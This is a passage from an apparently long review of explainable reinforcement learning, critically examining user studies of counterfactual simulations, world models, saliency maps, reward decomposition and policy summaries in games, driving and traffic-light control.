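| COViz | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward decomposition | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward decomposition | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination scored significantly higher than every other condition in both studies, while COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly in either. Amitai and colleagues conclude that COViz is useful by itself and that both single explanations beat guessing. The figures don't clearly support these conclusions, because the paper reports no test of COViz alone against the plain summary, and guessing between two options would give 0.5. The questions may have had another option, but the paper describes them as comparisons of two.

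The combination's success is easier to accept because it appeared twice, with different designs. A viewer who sees the car drift right can't tell whether it did so for speed or for the lane, but the reward bars can show which. However, the combined version showed reward bars for both actions, while the bars-only version seems to have shown them only for the chosen action, so some of the improvement may come from the extra bars rather than the video.

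Participants did not prefer the explanations that helped them most. In the second study, 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last, which one participant called too confusing. In the first study, the group that saw only the plain summary had the lowest score but the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

### Good luck and bad luck

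COViz varies the agent's action, but a simulation can also keep the agent's policy fixed and vary what the environment does. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) do this in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning* to show a best case, a worst case and a most probable case for the next few steps.

Finding the exact extremes takes too much computation, so the researchers treat the environment as a second agent. They train one environment policy to maximise the original agent's reward and another to minimise it. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. Each move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and to either side otherwise, so the reward-minimising policy learns which slips will push the agent into a hole.

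To check the results, the researchers generated 10,000 random futures from each state and counted how many were no worse than the supposed worst case. On a small map, every future from all seven starting states met this test. On a larger map, the average over 20 states fell to 83%, partly because the environment policies had little experience of the areas the agent avoids. On a third map, the hostile environment never learned to harm the agent because the agent's route gave it no opportunity. This is a useful finding about the agent's policy that a video of typical play would not have revealed.

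The three cases give little information about how likely each outcome is. Any particular sequence of five slips in Frozen Lake has a probability of 1 in 243, including the "most probable" case, which is only one of many equally probable futures. A person who sees a best and a worst case side by side could easily think they are about equally likely.

### A language model that questions the simulator

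Users don't usually phrase their questions as alternative actions. The language model in *TalkToAgent* also accepts questions about a style of control, such as what would happen if the controller were more conservative. It answers that question by simulating a version of the controller whose actions change more gradually. It can also simulate a completely different control strategy.

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes AXIS, in which a language model chooses which simulations to run. It can simulate a car taking a different action, or remove a car from the scene and run it again. In one driving scenario, a user asks why a car moved into the left lane. When the simulator stops a second car from merging, the first car stays in its lane, which shows that the first car's choice depended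 on what the second car did.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models in ten driving scenarios. A sixth model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations in place of human participants, rating their correctness from 1 to 5 against an expert's account. AXIS raised every model's average rating, by 0.23 to 0.64 points. With AXIS explanations, the judge also identified a car's goal more accurately for four of the five models, but it predicted the next action more accurately for only two and less accurately for the other three.

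These comparisons favour AXIS because it produced an explanation in each of up to ten rounds of questions, and the researchers used the one the judge had rated highest. The baseline produced only one explanation. The judge also gave low ratings to explanations without exact times and distances, though people might not want that detail. Gyevnár and colleagues plan a study with human participants.

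### What the world would have had to be like

Knowing what another action would have led to doesn't always explain why the agent didn't choose it. If a warehouse robot leaves a pallet behind, the robot's owner already knows that picking up the pallet would have moved it. The owner wants to know why the robot didn't pick it up, and the reason might be the pallet's colour.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, try to answer this with two world models. Their agent uses DreamerV3, a method that trains the policy largely on futures imagined by a world model. This forward model predicts what follows from a state and an action. A reverse model predicts what came before:

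$$\text{forward: } P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t), \qquad \text{reverse: } P(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

The researchers train the reverse model on the same stored experience, with the steps in reverse order. To explain a decision, the forward model first predicts the result of the action the user wanted. The reverse model then uses that result to produce a picture of the situation that should have come before it. The user can compare this picture with the actual situation and, ideally, change the environment so that the agent does what they want.

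In the study, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a modified version of the game Crafter. The recipes included lava, so common sense was little help. The researchers had trained each agent in a fixed layout and then moved, removed or blocked an object. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the reverse model's picture beside each snapshot. All participants had to choose which object had been changed and the right description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both.

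| What the researchers changed | Correct with pictures (%) | Correct without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe didn't need | 27.0 | 3.0 |
| Moved an essential object | 86.5 | 33.3 |
| Blocked an essential object | 62.2 | 27.3 |
| Removed an essential object | 83.8 | 42.4 |
| All four | 64.9 | 26.5 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The group with pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and took about as long as the other group.

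The pictures clearly helped people find the fault, but it is less clear whether they show what would make the agent choose another action. The forward model predicts what happens when the user's action is applied to the actual situation, so the actual situation is already a correct answer to what came before the predicted result. The reverse model produces a different picture because it learned from episodes in which everything was in its usual place, so it tends to fill in whatever is missing.

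Participants in this study needed exactly that. The agents had trained on only one layout, so the pictures would resemble it, and people could look for differences between the old layout and the new one. Participants without pictures had never seen the old layout. A screenshot from training might have worked just as well, but no group received one. Singh and colleagues also don't report the most direct test of the explanation, which would be to put an agent into the situation in a generated picture and see whether it takes the desired action.

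The researchers made the agents brittle so that they would fail in a simple game. An agent trained in many layouts would have no single usual world for the reverse model to restore. Singh and colleagues also warn that both models depend on what the agent explored in training and may be unreliable in situations the agent rarely visited.

### A tree of possible futures at a junction

SPOT is a more recent method intended to show an operator whether to follow an agent's advice. In *SPOTting the Future*, Gozlan and Goldman (2026) apply it to an agent that controls the traffic lights at a four-way junction. Every five seconds, the agent chooses one of four phases, each giving different lanes a green light.

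SPOT builds a tree of possible futures from the current state:

1. It draws 100 actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. For an agent that has only Q-values, it first converts them to probabilities with a softmax.
2. It counts how often each action came up and makes one branch for each.
3. It simulates each of these actions once to get the next state.
4. It repeats the process from every new state until the tree is three actions deep.

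Suppose that of the first 100 draws, 83 are phase 1, 12 are phase 2 and five are phase 3. The main path starts with phase 1 and then follows the highest count at each level. The alternative starts with phase 2 and then does the same. For each path, SPOT extracts the rewards, the critic's value estimates, the policy's confidence, the queues and other quantities, and classifies each as rising, falling or flat. It discards weak trends, turns the rest into votes for one path or the other, and adds up the votes. Depending on the total, the operator sees TRUST, WATCH or INTERVENE, with a short summary of the reasons.

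Gozlan and Goldman prove that, as the number of draws grows, the action with the highest count becomes almost certain to be the policy's most probable action. They also show that the counts are no better than chance when the policy is nearly uniform, so with four phases the highest count would belong to the wrong action 75% of the time. These results apply to the counts, not the simulated futures. The counts only estimate probabilities that the program already has, because it needs them to draw the actions. Drawing can even lose information. An action with a probability of 1% is absent from 100 draws 37% of the time, so the tree may have no branch for it if an operator asks about it.

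### The blocked lane

Gozlan and Goldman compared SPOT with SHAP, which scores how much each input contributed to a decision, by placing a stationary car on the northbound lane for ten minutes. The car was too far from the junction for the sensors to detect the queue behind it, so the agent's input continued to show light traffic. Ten seconds after the blockage began, the agent strongly favoured keeping the current phase. SPOT displayed INTERVENE and suggested another phase that would reduce waiting. SHAP showed which inputs had led to the agent's choice but did not indicate a problem.

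Gozlan and Goldman take this as evidence that looking ahead reveals problems that explanations of a single moment miss. But SHAP could not have revealed the blocked lane, because the agent had no information about the blockage, so it played no part in the decision. SPOT used a simulator that included the stationary car. At a real junction, the simulator would include the car only if someone had already reported it.

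It's also unclear whether the blockage caused the warning. Three actions cover only 15 seconds, and the warning came before much of a queue could have formed. Four minutes later, with the lane still blocked, SPOT displayed TRUST. The paper doesn't report how often INTERVENE appears in normal traffic, or whether following the advice shortened waiting times. The researchers plan a user study but hadn't run one.

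### What would happen and what the agent expected

The blocked lane also shows that a simulated future may be unrelated to the agent's reasons, as may the forecasts of Patel and colleagues' reward predictor. Suppose a warehouse robot avoids a short aisle because it was usually blocked during training, although it is clear now. A simulation will show only that the short aisle is faster. A belief map would show that the robot still expects to get stuck there.

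Yau and colleagues list several causes of such mismatches. The environment may be random or may have changed since training, and other agents in it may behave differently. The learning method may have a systematic bias. Or the agent, like the badly trained blackjack agent, may have learned from stored experience that doesn't represent what it now encounters.

This matters more to someone looking for the cause of a mistake than to someone deciding whether to accept an action, who needs to know what will happen.

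A world model inside the agent may come closer to the agent's expectations. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (2024), Wenninghoff uses a DreamerV3 agent's own world model and policy to generate an imagined future without using the real environment. If the model has learned that the aisle is blocked, the imagined future will include the blockage. This future is only indirect evidence of what the agent expects, because DreamerV3 generates imagined futures to train its policy and doesn't need to generate one before each action. The prototype's images were also small and blurred, and the imagined world changed when the agent walked in a circle back to its starting point.

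### Does the world model respond to the action?

A world model can make good predictions and still be useless for comparing actions. Suppose a robot's push would move a block to 10 cm, and a harder push would move it to 14 cm. One model predicts 20 and 24 cm. Another predicts 12 cm for both. The second model's predictions are much closer to the correct positions, but they don't show that the harder push moves the block farther.

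Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, measure this kind of error. They change one action slightly and compare the true change in the outcome, $\Delta$, with the change the model predicts, $\hat\Delta$. Over many trials, with larger true changes counting for more, their score is

$$AP = \frac{\sum_i \lVert\hat\Delta_i - \Delta_i\rVert}{\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i\rVert}$$

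A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the change in action scores 1. In the example, the first model scores 0 because its error is the same for both pushes, and the second scores 1. A score above 1 means the model's prediction of the difference is worse than predicting no difference.

The researchers took a published world model for a robot arm and retrained the part that predicts what happens next on three kinds of data, with 100,000 interactions each. The arm had to push a cube or insert a peg into a box. These are the errors five steps after the altered action:

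| Training data | Cube: position error | Cube: AP | Peg: position error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Expert demonstrations with random noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Even coverage of the workspace | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

The clearest example comes from the peg task one step ahead. The models trained on demonstrations with and without noise both had a position error of 0.025, but their AP scores were 0.65 and 0.89 respectively. Expert demonstrations contain few examples of other actions, so a model can learn what usually happens without learning how the outcome depends on the action. Adding noise to the actions supplies some. But on the cube one step ahead, the model trained with noise did worse than the one trained without it. Ten steps ahead in the peg task, all three models scored above 1.

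Even a perfect prediction would score 0.37 for the cube and 0.19 for the peg, because the researchers had to read the positions out of the network's internal state. The experiment also used little data and only two tasks, so it doesn't show that world models in general respond badly to actions. Still, it shows that a model that accurately predicts the agent's chosen future may not accurately predict the foil, which is by definition something the agent tends not to do.

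Driving models can have the same problem. If drivers in the training data nearly always follow the lane, a model may predict the road ahead well but still predict lane-following when given a swerve. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) therefore adds 1,350 alternative drives in 150 recorded scenes to the usual test drives. The alternatives range from common manoeuvres to ones unlike anything in the training data.

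### Two actions with the same luck

COViz and SPOT avoid these errors by using a real simulator, but in a random environment, simulating each action only once can still give the wrong answer. SPOT's counts can be mistaken for numbers of simulations. A count of 83 on a branch means that SPOT drew that action 83 times but simulated what followed only once. If the action causes a traffic jam one time in ten, about nine trees in ten will show no jam.

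Luck also distorts comparisons between actions. Suppose one action earns 10 points on average and another earns 8, and chance adds or subtracts 5 with equal probability. If each action is simulated once, with independent luck, the worse action comes out ahead a quarter of the time, with 13 points against 5. Averaging many simulations of each action would fix this. So would giving both actions the same luck, because the better one would then always win by 2 points.

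A simulator that can replay the same random events can also show what would have happened if the agent had turned left at a particular moment, given the chance events that actually occurred. This is different from what would usually happen if the agent turned left, which is an average over chance events. An ordinary world model can't show what would have happened in that particular case, because it predicts from the state and action alone and doesn't use what happened afterwards.

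*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proposes a simple correction. Let $\mu(z_t,a)$ be the model's prediction for action $a$ in situation $z_t$, and let $z_{t+1}$ be what actually followed. The estimate for another action $a'$ is

$$\hat z'_{t+1} = z_{t+1} + \mu(z_t,a') - \mu(z_t,a)$$

The observed outcome already includes the effect of luck, and the model supplies only the difference between the actions. Suppose a boat steers north and the model predicts that it will travel 10 metres north, but a current also carries it 3 metres east. The ordinary prediction for steering east is 10 metres east, and the corrected one is 13 because it includes the current. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) use the same idea in training to separate an action's effect from luck. They find that such models are easier to learn than ordinary ones when the environment is harder to predict than the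 effects of the agent's actions.

The correction assumes that luck would have had the same effect whatever the agent did. This is reasonable when comparing two steering directions. But if the alternative had been to drop anchor, the formula would still shift the boat's predicted position 3 metres east, even though the anchor would have held the boat in place.

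## Do people understand an agent better when they see both its attention and its predictions?

An attention map and a prediction each leave out what the other shows, so giving people both seems better, but it also gives them much more to read. Anderson and colleagues tested the combination in an experiment they first reported in 2019. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) added an analysis of how much effort the explanations took and how people used them.

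### Fourteen decisions in a tank game

The researchers built a simple strategy game so that every participant would consider the same few decisions. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into four quarters. Each quarter contains an enemy or friendly object, such as a fort, a town, a city or another tank, and the agent has to attack one of them. It earns points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points for damage to itself or friendly objects. After destroying its target, it moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the game ends when it dies. Participants followed 14 decisions across four games.

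The agent had learned six separate Q-values, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three types of object (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities). With four possible targets, each decision had 24 reward bars.

The saliency maps showed what affected these bars. To make them, a program altered one property of one object at a time and measured how much a Q-value changed. It could turn an enemy into a friend, turn a large fort into a small one, turn a fort into a city, remove a tank, or change an object's health by 30%. Each bar had five maps, one for each property.

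The 124 participants came from Oregon State University. None studied computer science or had taken an AI course, but 78% had played strategy games of this kind for at least ten hours. The researchers divided them into four groups of 30 to 32 people, who saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. Besides the bars, the group with both saw four rows of maps, while the group with maps alone saw only the row for the action the agent chose.

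At each decision, participants first saw the game map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack and wrote down why. They then saw what the agent did and the explanation for it. They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 for each of the others.

### How the researchers scored people's descriptions

After the last decision, participants described how the agent worked. The researchers scored these descriptions as a measure of each person's mental model. Four basic ideas were worth 25 points each: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies instead of friends, and it prefers large targets with a lot of health. More detailed observations earned 5 or 10 extra points, and mistakes lowered the score by up to 15. For example, someone who wrote that the agent tried to preserve its own tank lost 15 points, because the agent did not try to do this.

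The group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither (p = 0.005), by about 23 points judging by the published figures. To separate the effects of the two explanations, Anderson and colleagues compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, and then did the same for saliency maps. The bars made a significant difference (p = 0.0123). The maps had a weaker effect, which was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.0858).

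The 2020 paper concludes that people needed both explanations together to do significantly better than with no explanation. Neither version of the paper reports a test comparing the combination with reward bars alone, so this result doesn't show that the combination was better than reward bars. One group can differ significantly from the control group while another narrowly fails to, even if the two groups hardly differ from each other.

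The scoring may also have favoured the bars. The tutorial described them as the AI's prediction of its future score, which nearly gives away that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this point, 36 had seen the bars. Learning this does help someone who knows nothing about reinforcement learning understand the agent, but a one-sentence introduction might have taught them the same thing.

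### Paranoia and last-ditch attacks

People in different groups also noticed different things about the agent. For example, some noticed the "paranoia" in its reward bars, which often showed heavy predicted penalties for harming friends, even though the trained agent attacked friends only when it had no other target. This error arose because the agent was trained with decomposed SARSA, which factors the agent's random moves into its predictions.

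Only eight people noticed the paranoia, and all of them were among the 62 who had seen the reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of all eight coming from that group would have been less than 1%. But about seven in eight of the people who saw the bars missed the error, even though it was on display throughout the session.

Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die, attacking whatever it could damage most. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, ten had seen the maps. This is much weaker evidence, because a majority at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. It is also unclear why maps of health and size would reveal a change of strategy better than a forecast of the points at stake.

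Experience with strategy games was less strongly correlated with description scores among people who saw reward bars. The correlation was 0.44 for people with no explanation and 0.31 for those with maps alone, but close to zero for those with bars alone and slightly negative for those with both. The bars may have shown people something that experienced players could otherwise work out for themselves, although correlations in groups of about 30 are imprecise.

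### A better description did not mean better predictions

People who saw both the agent's attention and its predictions were not consistently the best at predicting its next move, which suggests that the combination did not give them a generally better understanding of the agent. Each of the four groups did best at several of the 14 decisions, and no group showed signs of improving over the session. At four decisions, at least 75% of people without any explanation predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help.

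Reward bars did help at decision 4. An enemy tank was attacking a friendly city, and most people expected the agent to stop it. The agent attacked another enemy instead, and 77% of participants predicted its choice wrongly. Of those who got it right, 68% had seen reward bars. None of the six types of reward was for damaging a tank, so the agent had little to gain from attacking one. Participants with bars could have seen this at decision 3, where a tank was the only enemy. The two groups with bars also did best at decision 7, the other decision in which the agent ignored a tank.

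At decision 10, the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies. Nobody in the group with bars alone predicted this, although random guessing would have given about eight correct answers. The group with both explanations did best, but no better than guessing. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people needed the saliency maps to see how much the agent's own health mattered. One participant with both explanations reasoned this way, expecting the agent to choose a target that gave it enough benefit while preserving its health. Since so few people answered correctly, this is only a possible reason for the result.

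Decision 6 shows how a good description can lead to a wrong prediction. One participant who had seen no explanations used a cruder rule and correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the lowest health. Another, who had seen both explanations, considered the agent's own health, then which objects were friends, and then a rule that the agent attacks enemies with more health, and so chose the wrong target. Participants could still earn credit for describing that last rule, because it was true of the agent in general.

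The explanations could also help only to a limited extent because participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so they had to apply what they had learned from earlier ones. Many of those with reward bars tried to imagine the next bars, doing so at about 3.5 of the 14 decisions on average, compared with once for people who had only saliency maps. But estimating six kinds of future reward for four targets is difficult, and imagining the bars did not reliably lead to the right answer.

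The bars may also have drawn attention away from the game. People given only the bars as an explanation referred to the current situation on the map at 9.1 of the 14 decisions, significantly less often than the other groups. Those given no explanation did so at 11.6.

### Too much to read

At decisions 6, 9 and 11, the group that saw both explanations predicted least accurately and the group that saw neither predicted most accurately. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to information overload. One participant who saw both explanations complained that finding the main reason for a move from the maps and bars was "confusing all around".

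The time people took supports this account. The researchers estimated how long someone with both explanations should need by adding the extra time taken by the group with maps and the group with bars to the average time of the group with neither. People with both took longer than this at every decision. They also ran out of time on 17 decisions (about 4% of their total), compared with ten (less than 1%) for the other three groups combined.

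But the estimate assumes that people with both explanations read the same number of maps as the group with maps alone. The 2020 paper acknowledges that people with both explanations had four rows to read instead of one. The extra time might therefore come from reading more maps rather than from relating maps to bars. An experiment that showed both groups the same single row could separate these causes.

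Participants also rated their effort on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Reward bars helped people describe the agent, but those who saw them, with or without maps, reported significantly more mental demand than those who saw only maps (p = 0.007). People who saw both explanations also felt more pressed for time than the other groups' ratings would suggest.

People who saw both the maps and the bars mostly relied on the bars. In 91% of the cases where they imagined the next explanation, they imagined only the bars, and just two people ever combined the bars with the maps when doing this.

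### Choosing which moments to show

Anderson and colleagues chose the 14 decisions themselves, aiming for some variety but also some similar situations that participants could compare. An agent in normal use makes thousands of decisions, so someone has to choose which to explain, unless a policy summary is used to select them automatically.

HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, looks for moments when a wrong move would be costly. It runs the agent many times and scores the importance of each state as the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values:

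$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The program keeps the highest-scoring states, up to a fixed number, and shows each one in a short clip with the moments before and after it. These clips can all look alike if the agent often faces the same kind of danger. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. This leaves room for states that are less important but different.

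In earlier experiments with a total of 88 people, participants watched summaries of two Pac-Man agents and judged which one played better. They were right more often with either version of HIGHLIGHTS than with clips chosen at random.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, had to change the formula for the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man. The game's nine actions include near-duplicates, such as left and up-left, and an agent may ignore some of them in training, which leaves their Q-values arbitrarily low. The researchers therefore used the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values.

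This solves one problem, but a summary that uses the new formula will favour moments with a single good move and may leave out dangers that the agent can escape in several ways. Suppose an agent's Q-values at a junction are 30 for left, 29 for up and 5 for right, where a ghost is waiting. The original formula gives the junction an importance of 25 because going right is much worse than going left, but the new one gives it an importance of 1 because going up is almost as good as going left.

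### Saliency maps added to a summary

Huber and colleagues used these summaries to test how much saliency maps add when people also see a good selection of moments. They recruited 133 people online and divided them into four groups. Two groups saw five randomly chosen clips of each agent, and two saw five clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. In each pair, one group's clips had a green saliency map overlaid.

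The maps came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that follows only the strongest input through each convolutional layer after the first. It highlights smaller areas than the usual version, which marked almost everything in the maze.

The researchers had trained three agents. One received the game's normal rewards, one earned points only for power pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy and described the strategy in their own words. Then they compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf. They received a small payment for choosing the better player. They could not see the in-game score.

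In the table, the object score is the total for all three agents, with points for correct objects and deductions for wrong ones.

| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score | Better agent chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | No | 2.50 | 70 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Yes | 2.55 | 71 |

The choice of clips mattered. Without maps, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV significantly improved both the object score (p = 0.008) and the choice of agent (p = 0.014). With maps, it significantly improved the object score (p = 0.00003) but not the choice of agent (p = 0.18). People who saw random clips without maps chose the better agent only slightly more often than they would have by guessing.

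Adding saliency maps did not significantly improve any result. The most promising result for the choice of agent was the rise from 54% to 65% with random clips (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, the average score for describing the strategies also rose, from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). Both increases could be small real effects or chance.

With random clips, the maps may even have done harm, since the object score fell from 1.50 to 0.73. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which gave p = 0.965. A test for a decline would have given a p-value of about 0.04. But they had not planned such a test, and they made many comparisons, so this result only justifies testing for the effect again.

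### Why the maps added so little

Participants rarely used the maps. Fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for choosing objects mentioned the green highlighting, and even fewer of their reasons for choosing between agents did. Some said the highlighting was hard to see in a moving video, and others didn't know how to interpret it. In a pilot study, one agent spread its attention widely because it had not yet learned what was important, but some people took this as a sign of a good agent that considered more information.

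People answered questions mainly about the agents' goals, which these maps were poorly suited to reveal. All three agents relied mostly on the area around Ms. Pac-Man, whatever their goal, and people who saw the maps mentioned this area more often. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries revealed goals better, because a clip can show the agent going straight for a power pill. Huber and colleagues conclude that maps and summaries complement each other, since maps show the information an agent uses and summaries show what it does.

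The method may also have been at fault. The maps changed too little when the researchers randomised the weights of the last layers, so they did little to distinguish between actions. A participant could not have learned from the maps why the agent went left instead of right.

The 17 participants who had studied or researched AI and completed the agent comparison did seem to benefit from the maps. With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, they chose the better agent an average of 2.5 times out of three with maps and 1.6 times without. Each group had only four or five of these participants, so this is weak evidence by itself, but saliency maps may be more useful to developers than to the general public.

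### Reward bars added to a summary

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports two experiments with the same four-group design, but with reward bars instead of saliency maps. In one, 127 people judged four motorway-driving agents, and in the other, 159 people judged three Pac-Man agents. For each pair of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the rightmost lane, participants said which one the agent preferred or whether it was indifferent.

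The bars helped in both experiments. On the motorway, both groups with bars did significantly better than both groups without them, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018. In Pac-Man, the p-values for the same comparisons were all below 0.001. Clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS helped more than random clips only in Pac-Man, and only for people who had no bars (p = 0.002). People who saw the bars did about as well with random clips as with HIGHLIGHTS clips.

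Septon and colleagues suggest that the combination still helped when an agent only slightly preferred one reward to another. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The table shows how many people correctly identified the preferred reward in the two closest cases.

| Group | Speed over lane changes (%) | Blue ghosts over normal pills (%) |
|---|---|---|
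| Random clips | 18 | 12 |
| HIGHLIGHTS clips | 26 | 30 |
| Random moments with bars | 44 | 20 |
| HIGHLIGHTS moments with bars | 55 | 31 |

Guessing among three possible answers would be right 33% of the time. No group did better than that in the Pac-Man case, so it is weak evidence that the combination helped people understand the agent. The driving result is more encouraging, but the uncertainty ranges for the two groups with bars overlap heavily, and the researchers picked out both cases after finding no overall difference.

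These experiments and the one with saliency maps don't necessarily show that predictions are more useful to people than attention. Huber (2024), in *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compares the Pac-Man experiments and offers several reasons why their results differed. Reward bars show what the agent expects to gain, whereas viewers have to work out how a bright region in a saliency map affects the agent's choice. The agent also learns the values shown in the bars during training and uses them to choose its actions. Finally, participants could study the bars beside a still picture, while the saliency maps moved with the video.

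The questions also suited the bars very well. Septon and colleagues asked which type of reward an agent preferred, and the bars showed the agent's estimate for each type under the same names. They acknowledge that the task may have been too well suited to reward decomposition. In Pac-Man, they even worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars displayed. The driving experiment is a better test because its answers came from rewards the researchers had set in advance.

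Saliency maps might have had just as large an advantage if people had been asked what an agent had seen. Neither Huber and colleagues nor Septon and colleagues gave anyone saliency maps and reward bars together, so their experiments can't show whether people benefit from having both.

### What it would take to test the combination

Of these experiments, only the tank game combined the two kinds of explanation, and it had too few participants to measure what one adds to the other. Scores within the groups had a standard deviation of about 31 points. With 30 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 points, which is roughly the gap between seeing both explanations and seeing neither. If adding maps to bars improved scores by half as much, each group would need about 120 people for the same chance of detecting it.

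A larger experiment would also need more than one kind of saliency map. Anderson and colleagues made their maps by altering the properties of whole objects, while Huber and colleagues traced scores backwards through the network. These methods measure different things, so a disappointing result with one kind of map doesn't show how people would do with a better one.

The games were also unusually easy to explain. The tank had four possible targets, and a person could read all 24 bars given enough time. The researchers note that StarCraft II has about $10^{26}$ possible actions, so a display would have to leave almost all of them out. How it chose which actions to show could matter as much as the choice of clips did in Pac-Man.

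To reduce overload, Anderson and colleagues recommend giving explanations on demand, and Huber and colleagues plan to show a policy summary first and add saliency maps on request. This would spare people explanations of easy decisions, but it depends on them knowing when they need help. At decision 4 of the tank game, many people wrongly expected the agent to attack the enemy tank and gave a sensible reason. They would have had little cause to ask for an explanation until the agent did something else.

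## Which explanations let people work out what an agent is trying to do?

In the tank game, people who described the agent well were not consistently better at predicting its next move. An explanation can therefore look useful or useless depending on the task researchers use to test it. In most studies, researchers have asked people to predict single actions or rate the explanation, but in a more recent test they ask people to name the agent's goal.

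### What each measure misses

Gyevnar and Towers argue in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that researchers should judge an explanation by whether it changes what people do, a property they call actionability. Their example is a small grid world in which soldiers protect farmers from skeletons. An agent controls one soldier, who is about to go north across a bridge to reach a farmer in danger.

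A researcher could ask people to predict the soldier's next action. The answer is easy to mark, but anyone who knows the game may guess it, and one step north reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps. The researcher also couldn't test any explanation that mentions the next action, because it would give the answer away.

Instead, people could choose the soldier's overall goal from a list, such as protecting the farmer, killing skeletons or dying as soon as possible. The researcher knows which reward the agent received in training, so the question has a right answer. But this test requires a separate agent for every goal, and it can't be used for explanations that name the goal. A sub-goal, such as crossing the bridge, falls between a single step and the whole plan. Gyevnar and Towers think sub-goals would be useful for debugging, but they know of no objective way to tell which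 one an agent is pursuing, so someone would have to label them by hand.

People could also say what change would make the soldier act differently. For example, moving the farmer three tiles closer would give the soldier time to attack the nearest skeleton. Asking for such a change is a poor test of explanations that show altered situations, because those explanations may contain the answer.

Written descriptions can reveal ideas researchers didn't think to ask about, but someone has to mark them. To limit bias, Huber and colleagues wrote their model answers before the study began and had an independent coder sort participants' responses. Their other task, choosing the better of two agents, is easier to mark, but a viewer can recognise skilful play without knowing what the agent is trying to do. Finding a fault is closer to a developer's work, but the result depends heavily on the fault. For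 example, the generated pictures that helped people notice a missing object in Crafter would be little use for finding an agent that reads hint pixels.

Ratings of satisfaction or trust show whether people like an explanation and might be willing to use it, but researchers also treat them as evidence that it works. *CausalXRL* (2026), for example, infers from high average ratings for understanding, satisfaction and sufficiency that participants found its explanations highly effective. In *ReShap* (2026), participants work out an agent's action from a readable version of its policy, then rate their trust in agents on a five-point scale. The paper calls the rating task trust calibration, but trust is well calibrated only if it matches how well an agent performs, which a rating alone can't show. Huber and colleagues asked people to choose the better agent, which makes it possible to compare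 their judgments with the agents' actual performance.

People can also give low ratings to explanations that help them. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) describes a method that alters a game screen just enough to make the agent choose another action. These images significantly improved people's understanding of the agents' strategies, but people were not satisfied with them. Gyevnar and Towers would keep the ratings but compare them with performance, and they recommend that every study include a condition without an explanation.

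### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and colleagues used goal naming in their 2025 study. They trained a DQN agent for each of four goals, with these rewards:

| Goal | Reward | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 per dot | Every two or three steps |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each | Every 20 to 30 steps |
| Survive | +0.5 | Every step |
| Lose a life | −0.5 | Every step until caught |

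The 100 participants came from an online recruitment site. Each question showed a game screen and an explanation of one agent's decision there, and asked which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video clip of the agent in a similar past situation;
- a forecast of the agent's rewards over the next 40 steps, as a chart with a short summary by a language model;
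- a sentence stating the agent's next action;
- a SARFA map of what most influenced that action.

Across the study, each of the 20 screens appeared equally often with all four agents, so people could not infer the goal from the screen alone. Someone who ignored the explanations would average 25%, whichever answers they preferred. That makes 25% a sound baseline, even though every group saw an explanation.

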